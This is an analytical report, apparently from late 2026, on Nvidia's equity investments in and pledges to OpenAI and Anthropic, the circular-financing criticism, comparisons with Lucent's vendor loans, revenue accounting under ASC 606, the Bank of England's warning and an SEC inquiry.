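Instead, OpenAI returned to private investors. That month it proposed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By the end of October it was seeking about $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reuters reported in early November that it had raised $11 billion. A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*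 (2026) gave a total of $15 billion, based on a social media post that cited CNBC.

EconoTimes reported that the round was still open as of 1 December and that OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. The article named no source for the new date, but the delay is consistent with what Altman said in September.

Huang's forecast about the timing was wrong, and OpenAI opened another private round within about six months of his talk. The company was struggling to reach its target, so it would probably have welcomed more money from Nvidia.

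It is unclear whether Nvidia has joined that round or agreed to join it. EconoTimes named none of the investors in its December report, and the $25 billion of commitments in Nvidia's July accounts predates OpenAI's September proposal. Any payments Nvidia made after March toward the original $30 billion would not count as a new investment, because Nvidia had agreed to them before Huang spoke.

If Nvidia has not invested in OpenAI again, the $30 billion investment remains its last in the company for now, though not for the reason Huang gave. If it has, the investment was not its last, but Huang had said only that it "might" be. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, so his successors will decide whether to buy shares before or during OpenAI's listing.

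## The pledge of up to $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2025

On 18 November 2025 Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang said in March 2026 that this investment would probably be Nvidia's last in the company. Nvidia paid part of the money in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round and, judging by its later accounts, had probably not paid the full amount when Huang spoke. The pledge gave Nvidia a far smaller stake than Amazon's or Google's, and both of those companies also supply Anthropic with chips of their own design. Nvidia could use its investment to win some of Anthropic's business but not to dictate which chips Anthropic used.

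### The three-way announcement

Nvidia made the pledge together with Microsoft, which promised up to $5 billion. Anthropic (2025), Nvidia and Microsoft announced the deal in nearly identical words. Anthropic "committed to purchase $30 billion of Azure compute capacity" from Microsoft and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity.

Anthropic promised Microsoft a fixed $30 billion, while Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest "up to" stated amounts and announced no minimum, payment dates or share price. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) added the two maximums together and dropped the "up to", as other outlets had done with the $100 billion for OpenAI.

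Nvidia's pledge to Anthropic was firmer than its letter of intent with OpenAI. The companies wrote that Nvidia and Microsoft "are committing to invest" in Anthropic, whereas in September Nvidia had said only that it "intends" to invest in OpenAI. Nvidia kept that distinction in its regulatory filing the day after the Anthropic announcement.

The announcement mentions a gigawatt of computing capacity twice, once as an addition to the Azure purchase and once as capacity "with NVIDIA Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems". These are more likely one gigawatt than two, because the companies wrote that Claude was expanding on Azure "powered by NVIDIA" and named no other cloud that would house a second. Axios counted them separately.

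At Huang's estimate of $35 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, Nvidia stood to sell three and a half times what it invested. The OpenAI letter had the same ratio, with $100 billion for ten gigawatts, but unlike the Anthropic announcement, it tied Nvidia's payments to construction.

Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to work together to make Anthropic's models run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would design future chips with Anthropic's workloads in mind. The announcement did not make Nvidia an exclusive supplier or a "preferred" one, the status it would have had under the OpenAI letter. Anthropic's version of the announcement ends with a sentence that is not in Nvidia's: "Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner."

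### How the pledge became shares

Anthropic completed its next funding round, Series G, on 12 February 2026, raising $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money (Anthropic, 2026). The round included "a portion of the previously announced investments from Microsoft and NVIDIA", but Anthropic did not say how large that portion was. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) correctly listed Nvidia among the investors, but a reader might have thought that Nvidia was adding to its pledge when it was paying part of it.

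At that valuation, the full $10 billion would have bought Nvidia 2.6 percent of Anthropic.

Nvidia's accounts do not show its payments to Anthropic separately. Nvidia spent $12.8 billion on shares in private companies in the quarter to 25 January, compared with $4.7 billion in the previous nine months (Nvidia, 2026). Anthropic is the only private company whose shares appear in that quarter's published highlights, so Nvidia may well have paid some of the pledged money before the round closed. In its annual report a month later, Nvidia warned investors that the OpenAI deal was not yet final, but the same passage mentions no payment still due to Anthropic. That could mean Nvidia had paid in full, or that it no longer had any doubt about the deal.

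Its accounts for July 2026 are more revealing, because by then Anthropic had sold shares at a much higher price. The company raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). Fortune (2026) was already using that valuation on 4 June. The effect on Nvidia's stake can be estimated in three steps:

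- If the $965 billion includes the new money, the existing shares were worth $900 billion, about 2.4 times the February valuation.
- A full $10 billion invested at the February price would have grown to about $24 billion, an unrealized gain of $14 billion.
- In a report filed in August, Nvidia put its total unrealized gains on shares in all private companies at $9.1 billion as of 26 July.

Series H gave Nvidia a new price for valuing its shares, so a gain of $14 billion on Anthropic alone should have appeared in that total. Part of the gap could come from shares Anthropic issued between the two rounds, or from discounts Nvidia applied because its shares carried weaker rights. The simpler explanation is that Nvidia bought only some of its shares at the February price, and either paid the rest of its pledge later at a higher share price or still owed it in July.

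By 4 March, Nvidia had therefore probably paid Anthropic some money, but less than the full $10 billion. Huang's phrase "our $10 billion investment in Anthropic" referred to the size of the pledge, and his $30 billion figure for OpenAI likewise included money that Nvidia had not yet paid.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that a later round included $15 billion of "previously committed hyperscaler capital". That equals the two November pledges combined, but probably by coincidence, because the term "hyperscaler" refers to companies that run very large clouds, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and does not usually cover Nvidia.

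### Anthropic's other chip suppliers

Anthropic wrote in February that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and gives each job to the chips that suit it best. *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* (Garfinkle, 2026) also lists AMD's GPUs and describes Anthropic as less dependent on Nvidia than some of its rivals. Anthropic had also reportedly looked into building its own chips.

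Amazon and Google had invested more than Nvidia, and Anthropic had committed to buy far more from them. The figures below for Amazon and Google come from Anthropic's final IPO prospectus and related reporting by Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Those for Microsoft and Nvidia come from the November 2025 announcement.

| Company | Investment before the IPO | What Anthropic agreed to buy |
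|---|---|---|
| Google | About $23 billion | At least $121.3 billion of services, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion of services, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | Up to one gigawatt of capacity using its systems |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion of Azure capacity |

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent. Amazon also held notes that would raise its share to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into stock. Nvidia's first investment had bought 2.6 percent at most, and Series H diluted that further.

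Even the two largest of these shareholders could not use their shares to influence Anthropic's choice of chips, because all their stock is in a non-voting class. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". Nvidia fits that description, so its shares probably carry no votes either.

Contracts give a supplier more influence than shares do. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a combined minimum of $231 billion "regardless of actual usage", so it has a strong reason to use the capacity it is paying for before renting more elsewhere. The $30 billion for Azure is about an eighth of the Google and Amazon total.

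Nvidia's competitors were also helping Anthropic pay for computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Broadcom, which works with Google on its chips, was financing Anthropic's use of those chips with $42 billion of notes. Anthropic could let the 9 percent interest build up instead of paying it in cash. Google had agreed to a further $30 billion of funding that it could tie to revenue targets. If vendor financing gives a supplier influence, Nvidia's competitors were gaining more of it than Nvidia was.

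Nvidia's money also mattered less as Anthropic grew. The full $10 billion would have been a third of the February round. By October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Nvidia's pledge was about 7 percent of the money raised and little more than 1 percent of the planned spending, so Anthropic could have done without it by then.

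Nvidia had a stronger position at OpenAI, with 5 gigawatts of capacity agreed in February 2026 and later the Ohio campus, almost entirely for Nvidia systems. Anthropic already relied heavily on Amazon and Google, and Nvidia was trying to win a larger share of its business.

The engineering work may have helped Nvidia more than its stake in Anthropic did. If Claude runs more cheaply on Nvidia's systems, Anthropic has reason to choose them whoever its shareholders are. Anthropic later bought more from Nvidia. Garfinkle reported in November 2026 that it was committing tens of billions of dollars for access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. The investment may have contributed, but Anthropic was growing so fast that it might have needed the chips anyway.

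### Where the money goes

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft would invest in Anthropic and that "in turn" Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. This is a fair summary of Microsoft's side, since Microsoft both invests in Anthropic and receives the $30 billion. For Nvidia, the summary conflates three payments between different companies.

Nvidia pays Anthropic up to $10 billion for shares and records the payment as an investment. The announcement did not restrict how Anthropic could use the cash, so Anthropic could spend it on salaries or on renting Google's chips.

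**Anthropic pays cloud companies for computing.** The $30 billion goes to Microsoft and has to cover buildings, electricity and Microsoft's profit as well as chips. Anthropic makes similar payments to Amazon and Google. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that it also rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a contract either side can cancel. Nvidia's investment covers only a small part of these bills. Anthropic also has money from other investors and from customers, who were paying it at a rate of $14 billion a year by February 2026.

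**Cloud companies pay Nvidia for hardware.** Only this payment counts as revenue for Nvidia. Microsoft has to install the systems before Anthropic can use them, so Nvidia can receive its money well before Anthropic has paid Microsoft for using them. If Anthropic later stopped paying, Microsoft would have to find another customer for the hardware.

Nvidia can only estimate how much of its revenue comes from AI labs that rent its chips from cloud providers. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its fiscal 2026 revenue this way. The company is probably OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not single out a second lab, which suggests that Anthropic's use of its chips still mattered much less to its sales in the year before Huang's talk.

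Huang estimates that Nvidia's equipment accounts for 70 percent of the cost of building a data center. If Microsoft spent all $30 billion from the Azure deal on building data centers with Nvidia systems, Nvidia would receive $21 billion, which is a rough upper limit. The real figure should be lower because part of Anthropic's payments covers electricity and Microsoft's profit.

Nvidia can also earn money from Anthropic's contracts with Nvidia's rivals. Amazon and Google both rent out Nvidia systems alongside their own chips, and Huang said in March that Nvidia was expanding capacity for Anthropic at Amazon as well as at Microsoft. Some of the $110 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon may therefore pay for Nvidia hardware.

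## Nvidia funding its own customers

Critics argue that part of Nvidia's revenue is its own money, coming back through the AI labs it invests in and the cloud companies those labs rent from. Nvidia replies that the sums are small and that its customers have other sources of income. Its accounts for fiscal 2026 and 2027 largely support that reply for past sales, because Nvidia's own money can explain only a modest part of those sales. But that part has grown quickly, and Nvidia could now lose more on its guarantees than on all its shares in private companies.

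### One dollar from Nvidia and back

In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia acknowledged that it was investing in "AI model makers that purchase our products directly or through CSPs", meaning cloud service providers. A dollar can travel around the loop in four steps:

1. Nvidia pays a lab one dollar for new shares. It has a dollar less in cash and a dollar more in shares, so it records no expense.
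2. The lab pays the dollar to a cloud company for computing power.
3. The cloud company spends the dollar on a data center. By Huang's estimate, about 70 cents of that pays for Nvidia's equipment, and the rest goes to builders and other suppliers.
4. Nvidia records the 70 cents as revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is about 75 percent. The equipment therefore cost it 17.5 cents, which leaves 52.5 cents of gross profit.

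Nvidia started with one dollar in cash. It now has shares recorded at one dollar and, before taxes and its other expenses, 52.5 cents in cash. The lab has spent the dollar and used up the computing power. The shares are still worth a dollar only if the lab turned that computing power into something valuable, such as a model that people pay to use.

The disagreement about circular financing is over whether outside customers will pay the lab enough to make Nvidia's investment sound. If they do not, Nvidia has in effect paid for its own sale, and it will find this out later, when its shares in the lab lose value.

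At most 70 cents of the dollar comes back to Nvidia, because the lab and the cloud company have other costs.

A dollar that Nvidia invests may still lead to more than 70 cents of sales if other people invest or lend because of it. Under the 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia would have sold about $3.50 of equipment for every dollar it invested, with most of the money coming from other people. Whether Nvidia's investment would have caused those additional sales depends on whether the other people would have put in their money anyway.

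Nvidia also has a more direct version of the loop, without a lab in the middle. It promises to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, that buy its equipment and rent it out. They can sell that capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes, and Nvidia sometimes gets a share of the income. If no one else wants the capacity, Nvidia pays to use chips it sold. It had $36 billion of these commitments at the end of July 2026.

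### What Nvidia gains and risks on each gigawatt

Under the OpenAI letter, for example, Nvidia would invest $10 billion per gigawatt and, by Huang's estimate, make $35 billion in sales. The margin is close to the 74.8 percent that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026.

| Billions of dollars per gigawatt | Shares keep their value | Shares become worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales | 35.00 | 35.00 |
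| Cost of making the equipment | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Gross profit | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| Loss on the shares | 0 | 10.00 |
| What Nvidia has left | 26.25 | 16.25 |

Nvidia's $10 billion investment equals 29 percent of the $35 billion sale and 20 percent of the gigawatt's $50 billion total cost. If the shares became worthless, Nvidia would lose 38 percent of its gross profit on the sale but keep $16.25 billion. It would be as if Nvidia had sold the equipment for $25 billion instead of $35 billion, at a gross margin of 65 percent, which is still higher than most manufacturers earn.

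High margins therefore make this kind of financing much safer for Nvidia than for an ordinary supplier. A company with a 20 percent gross margin would earn $7 billion on the same sale, so losing its $10 billion investment would leave it $3 billion worse off.

The example assumes, however, that the sale would not have happened without the investment. If the lab would have used the same chips anyway, Nvidia put $10 billion at risk and gained no sales. Even if the shares became worthless, the investment would pay off on average if it raised the chance of the sale by more than 38 percentage points, because 38 percent of $26.25 billion is about $10 billion.

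In March 2026 Huang described demand for chips as higher than "incredibly high". If that is right, Nvidia could have sold OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips to other customers, which weakens the charge that it has to fund demand for its own products. But in that case the investments also brought in few extra sales, and Nvidia has to justify them mainly by the returns on the shares or by the business they may secure later.

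Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI equals 17 percent of the roughly $175 billion in sales that the accompanying 5 gigawatts of computing capacity could bring. If the shares became worthless, Nvidia would lose less than a quarter of its gross profit on the equipment.

The guarantee for OpenAI's planned data centers in Ohio is riskier. At the same rate, the first 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $149 billion of sales and a gross profit of about $112 billion. If a badly timed default forced Nvidia to pay the full $105 billion, it would lose almost all of that profit, whereas a worthless stake would only have reduced the profit on the gigawatt in the table. Nvidia is unlikely to have to pay the full sum, since the covered amount builds up and shrinks in phases. The tenant would also probably need to replace its chips several times over the 20-year leases, which would bring Nvidia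 further sales.

### How much Nvidia has invested

Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The fiscal 2026 spending equaled 8 percent of its $215.9 billion in revenue.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies, private and listed, in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. It spent $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier. Nvidia's revenue for the nine months, including $115.8 billion in the third quarter, comes to about $294 billion. Its share purchases rose from 3 percent of revenue to 20 percent in a year.

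Not all of this money went to customers. In the first half of the fiscal year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares, while net additions to its holdings in private companies were $31.0 billion. Much of the rest probably went into listed companies. Some of the companies Nvidia funds supply or finance data centers rather than buy chips. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang left, told analysts in November that suppliers building new capacity might need "assistance in terms of capital", Osmonbekov reported. Nvidia's share purchases could therefore have paid for at most 20 percent of its revenue.

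Nvidia's investing also slowed slightly, to $15.7 billion in the third quarter (the nine-month total minus the first half) from an average of $21.2 billion a quarter in the first half. In the first half it also sold $7.2 billion of shares as well as buying them.

Besides buying shares, Nvidia has given the industry financial support that the $58.1 billion doesn't include. By the third quarter it had promised $32 billion to neoclouds and given credit guarantees of $118 billion, including the $105 billion for Ohio. In July it also had $20 billion of future data center leases that it expected to hand over to other companies.

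### Does Bloomberg's $70 billion include bonds?

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gave a much larger figure for fiscal 2026. It reported that Nvidia had used more than $70 billion of its cash as it increased its spending on the shares of partners and customers. The article lists $40.6 billion of marketable securities and $17.5 billion of private ones, or $58.1 billion together, which matches the nine-month figure for fiscal 2027 only by coincidence. The rest is probably the $13 billion that Nvidia paid the chip startup Groq in December 2025, which would bring the total to about $71 billion.

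The total includes government bonds. Nvidia defines marketable securities as listed shares and debt issued by governments, companies and banks. Companies with spare cash routinely buy such debt and replace bonds as they mature, which has nothing to do with funding customers.

Nvidia's annual cash flow statement does not separate the shares from the bonds, but its balance sheet shows that the listed shares it held at the end of fiscal 2026 were worth $17.7 billion. Even if Nvidia bought all of them that year, at least $22.9 billion of the $40.6 billion must have gone into bonds and other debt, unless it also bought and resold shares within the year.

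Nvidia probably spent even less on listed shares, because their value had risen. It recorded $8.9 billion of gains on all its shares during the year. According to *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026), a table drawn from its accounts, private companies contributed only about $2.3 billion of that after write-downs. Subtracting the other $6.6 billion puts the cost of the listed shares at around $11 billion.

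Nvidia therefore spent roughly $29 billion on other companies' shares in fiscal 2026, about 40 percent of Bloomberg's total. The payment to Groq does not belong in that sum either, because Nvidia received a technology license and some of Groq's employees in return, but no shares.

### The critics' case and Nvidia's replies

The case against Nvidia consists of a claim about past sales, a claim about the customers and a prediction about a downturn, and each can be right or wrong regardless of the others.

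**One criticism is that Nvidia's sales overstate real demand.** Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers. A year later, James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, was more cautious, telling Osmonbekov that a "really cynical" observer could conclude that Nvidia was "just generating their own demand".

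Nvidia replied to such criticism in a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts, denying that it relied on vendor financing to increase its revenue. It argued that its investments were small compared with its sales, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from outsiders.

The figures do not support Burry's claim, at least for Nvidia's own investments. If the whole $58.1 billion had gone to labs that spent it all on computing, and 70 cents of every dollar had come back to Nvidia, the company would have received about $41 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue for the nine months. Its revenue rose by about $146 billion from the same period a year earlier, so most of the growth must have come from other sources.

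In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia made $48.7 billion of its $89.0 billion data center revenue from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Most of them can afford chips without Nvidia's help. The other $40.3 billion came from AI clouds, industry and other businesses, a group that includes the neoclouds Nvidia supports. Sales to this group grew by 138 percent in a year, compared with 102 percent for the hyperscalers.

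The hyperscalers' purchases do not prove much about final demand, though, because some buy chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and have also invested in those labs. Burry's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the industry than of Nvidia. Huang answered the broader criticism by saying that the spending pays for itself. He argued that computing power produces tokens, and said in February 2026 that without tokens "there's no way to grow revenues" (Fortune, 2026). This supports the view that companies need computing power, but it does not establish that they will earn enough from it to cover the cost.

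Anthropic offers some evidence that they might. By February 2026 its customers were paying it more per year than Nvidia had pledged to invest in total. But it has roughly $800 billion of computing to pay for, so it needs either far more revenue or much more money from investors.

The investments that Nvidia described as small in its memo have since grown, from about 3 percent of revenue in the nine months before the memo to 20 percent in the same months a year later. Nvidia's denial of vendor financing is also harder to accept after August 2026, when it guaranteed OpenAI's leases in Ohio in exchange for near-exclusive use of Nvidia's systems there. Nvidia can hardly deny making such deals, but it could still say that it does not rely on them, because it would have enormous sales without them.

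**Too much depends on a few customers.** Nvidia has warned investors that a limited number of direct and indirect customers provide much of its revenue, and that this may continue. In July 2026, five direct customers accounted for 70 percent of the money customers owed Nvidia. The Bank of England has raised a related concern about the wider financial system.

Huang replied that the customer base had broadened. When Nvidia (2026) published its results in August, he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that several leading labs were now growing at the same time, along with startups and makers of open models. He did not name the lab but presumably meant OpenAI.

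Nvidia's sales figures partly support him. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers provided 23 and 16 percent of revenue. A year later, only one provided more than 10 percent, and its share was 16 percent. But direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that assemble Nvidia's chips into servers, so these figures don't measure how many labs use the chips. Selling to several labs is also not much safer than selling to one if they all depend on the same investors' confidence in AI.

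Kisner argued that if spending on AI faltered, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as its shares in AI companies lost value. "You feel more pain because you're kind of double exposed here," he said.

Nvidia would have other problems at the same time. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity. It can cancel or change some of these agreements, but others would leave it paying for components it no longer needed. It also could not sell its stakes in other companies quickly, because more than three quarters of its holdings in listed companies were temporarily restricted from sale and shares in private companies are hard to sell.

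Kisner conceded that Nvidia generates enough cash to afford the investments, and its accounts support this. If every private company in its portfolio had failed in July, Nvidia would have lost shares recorded at $47.9 billion, less than the $65.3 billion profit it earned in the following quarter. Losing all its listed shares as well would have cost about four and a half months' profit at that rate.

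Kisner's argument is correct, but a fall in sales would do Nvidia far more damage than the investment losses that came with it. If revenue dropped by half from its third-quarter level and the margin held, Nvidia would lose about $43 billion of gross profit every quarter for as long as the slump lasted.

Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia was willing to help finance selected customers' data centers after looking "very deeply" at each company and its plans. Kisner expected her to continue Huang's approach with "a little more conservatism".

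### Lucent's loans to phone companies

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent Technologies, an American maker of telephone and network equipment. In the late 1990s investors poured money into new phone and internet companies, and Lucent competed for their orders by offering them loans to buy its equipment. By the end of 2000, it had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

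Winstar Communications, which offered wireless connections to office buildings, was one of the largest borrowers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. In April 2001 Winstar filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent, accusing it of withholding a payment Winstar had been counting on. Many other new phone companies failed around the same time.

Lucent too was hurt less by bad loans than by the loss of its customers. In fiscal 2001 it set aside more than $2 billion for customer loans and other bills that it did not expect to collect. Its total loss that year was about $16 billion, mostly from restructuring and write-downs as orders collapsed. Its annual revenue fell from almost $29 billion in fiscal 2000, excluding businesses it later spun off, to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002.

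| | Lucent around 2000 | Nvidia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main support for customers | Loans and loan guarantees | Share purchases and lease guarantees |
| Amount | About $8 billion committed | $58.1 billion of shares in nine months, $118 billion of guarantees |
| Supplier's finances | Needed emergency bank credit in early 2001 | $74.4 billion of cash from operations in six months |
| Typical customers | New phone companies with large debts and few subscribers | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and labs with fast-growing revenue |

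Lucent and Nvidia both put money into young companies that could not pay for all their equipment from their own income, during booms that made those companies' prospects look better than they might otherwise have. Each supplier's sales and the value of its financing depended on the same forecasts. Lucent's customers built more network capacity than people would pay for, and Nvidia's critics expect the same to happen with data centers.

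The most important difference is the supplier's financial strength. Lucent had little spare cash, so when its customers stopped paying, it soon had trouble with its own lenders. Nvidia can pay for its investments from its profits, but it has begun to borrow as well. It issued $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, during a half-year when it spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares and $39.0 billion buying back its own.

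A lab also does not have to repay Nvidia for its shares, so the investment cannot push the lab into default as a loan could. If the lab succeeds, Nvidia shares in the profit, while a lender gets back only its money with interest. But if the lab fails, lenders are paid first and shareholders usually get nothing, so Nvidia takes more risk per dollar invested than Lucent did per dollar lent.

Nvidia's guarantees resemble Lucent's loans more closely than its share purchases do, because Nvidia has to pay when a customer cannot. The guarantees total $118 billion, about a third of Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October 2026. Lucent's commitments were a smaller share of its revenue. Most of the risk to Nvidia lies in the future, as the first phase in Ohio is not due until fiscal 2029.

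Nvidia also extends ordinary credit to some customers. Payment is normally due soon after delivery, but Nvidia has given buyers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay on orders for large data centers. At the end of July, customers owed it $63.1 billion, equal to about 60 days of sales at that quarter's rate, up from about 51 days in January. The increase is modest, and the customers' credit ratings make this much less risky than lending to Winstar was.

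### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

The Bank was mostly concerned with the hyperscalers. It estimated that they would issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal reported that their total exposure had passed $4 trillion. That figure is the sum of their debts and commitments not recorded as debt on their balance sheets, such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees,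 rather than a forecast of losses.

The six companies in the $4 trillion calculation are Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Nvidia is not among them, so its own guarantees would add to that total. The Bank argues that when the same firms are each other's investors, customers and guarantors, trouble at one can spread to the others by routes that outsiders cannot easily see.

This weakens one reply to Nvidia's critics, that most of the money spent on its chips comes from outside the company. The reply is true, but a growing part of that money comes from the bond market. If lenders lost confidence, the hyperscalers would have less to spend on chips, however little Nvidia had invested in its customers. The Bank did not predict this, and according to the Morningstar report, it also thinks the AI boom is supporting global growth.

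### What the accounting rules require

Critics sometimes suggest that Nvidia should subtract its investments from its revenue. The American accounting standard for revenue, ASC 606, requires this in some cases. A seller that pays a customer has to deduct the payment from revenue unless it gets something distinct in return. If the seller pays more than that thing is worth, it deducts the excess.

The rule prevents companies from hiding discounts. If a shop sells a television for $1,000 and hands the buyer $200 in cash, it has really sold the television for $800. Nvidia applies the same principle to rebates and to money it gives partners for marketing, subtracting both from revenue.

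Buying a customer's shares is different, because the shares are worth something. For the gigawatt in the earlier example, the outcome would depend on their fair value:

| What Nvidia gets for its $10 billion | Revenue to report | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Shares worth $10 billion | $35 billion | 75 percent |
| Shares worth $7 billion | $32 billion | 73 percent |
| Nothing | $25 billion | 65 percent |

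An accountant therefore mainly needs to determine whether Nvidia paid a fair price. Purchases of private shares by other investors in the same round on similar terms are good evidence that the price was fair. SoftBank bought OpenAI shares at the same valuation and does not sell chips to OpenAI, so it had less reason than Nvidia to overpay.

A seller also cannot avoid the rule simply by splitting a deal into two contracts. Nvidia treats several agreements with one customer as a single contract if they are related closely enough to be, in effect, one deal. But when a lab rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft, Nvidia's customer is Microsoft, and the lab is Microsoft's customer. The standard covers some payments to those who buy the seller's products from its customer. How far that applies to a lab that only rents computing power is a matter of judgment.

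Nvidia records gains and losses on the shares it owns under "other income", separately from revenue. If a lab failed, Nvidia would write off its shares on that line, and the revenue and gross margin it had already reported would stay the same. Gross margin therefore doesn't include what it cost Nvidia to support the sale.

When Nvidia's investments rise in value, the same line increases its reported profit. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares, 17 percent of its profit before tax. In the third quarter, according to Osmonbekov, the gain shrank to $1.8 billion, after a loss of about $1 billion on private companies. Investors judging the performance of Nvidia's chip business should exclude these gains.

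Nvidia can also help set the prices used to value its stakes in private companies. When a private company sells shares at a new price, Nvidia revalues the similar shares it already owns, even if it is one of the buyers. If it owned shares that cost $10 billion and joined a later round at twice the price, it could record a gain of up to $10 billion on the old shares. The risk of an inflated price is greatest when Nvidia leads a round, and smaller when independent investors provide most of the money, as they did in Anthropic's rounds in 2026.

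Nvidia's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, approved the accounts for fiscal 2026 on 25 February 2026. Auditors have to identify matters that required especially difficult judgments, and the only one the firm named was Nvidia's estimates of how much of its inventory, and of the goods it had promised to buy, might exceed demand. The firm did not name revenue or Nvidia's investments in private companies.

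### The SEC inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had opened a civil investigation of Nvidia, including whether its disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that SEC enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent that day.

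The New York Times confirmed the SEC inquiry through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage. Neither newspaper nor Reuters could establish which accounting issues the SEC was looking at, and the inquiry may end without charges. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and Nvidia did not respond.

In 2025, Nvidia began breaking down its sales by the country where a customer has its headquarters instead of its billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the list. The change drew press attention because American authorities had investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China. It remains unclear whether the SEC's inquiry is related to the change, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

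No published report connects the inquiry to Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic or other customers. The one accounting change journalists have identified affects where Nvidia reports its sales, not who financed them.

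## Whether the expected listings explain the statement

Huang said he expected no further investment in OpenAI because the company was about to go public. This could explain why Nvidia expected to make no more purchases of the same size and kind. But investors can still buy shares in a company after it lists, and Nvidia was already investing in listed companies. Journalists and analysts have suggested other motives, including criticism of circular financing and friction with Anthropic. Nvidia's conduct later in 2026 counts against most of them. The strongest is that Nvidia could sell chips to the labs without buying more of their shares, which is compatible with Huang's own reason.

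### Huang's argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

- OpenAI and Anthropic will both go public soon.
- Once a company goes public, Nvidia loses the chance to invest in it.
- Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore probably its last.

Huang made this argument explicitly only about OpenAI, but Babu applied it to both labs. TechCrunch questioned the official reason in a March 2026 analysis.

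Huang reasonably expected both companies to go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, and OpenAI had filed confidentially by June but later postponed the listing. His claim that a listing ends the chance to invest is the weak part of the explanation.

Private companies often raise money until shortly before an IPO. OpenAI's funding round was still open when Huang spoke, and other investors added $12 billion to it that month. By early June, five months before its listing, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion privately. Nvidia therefore would have had time to invest privately again even if both labs had listed on schedule.

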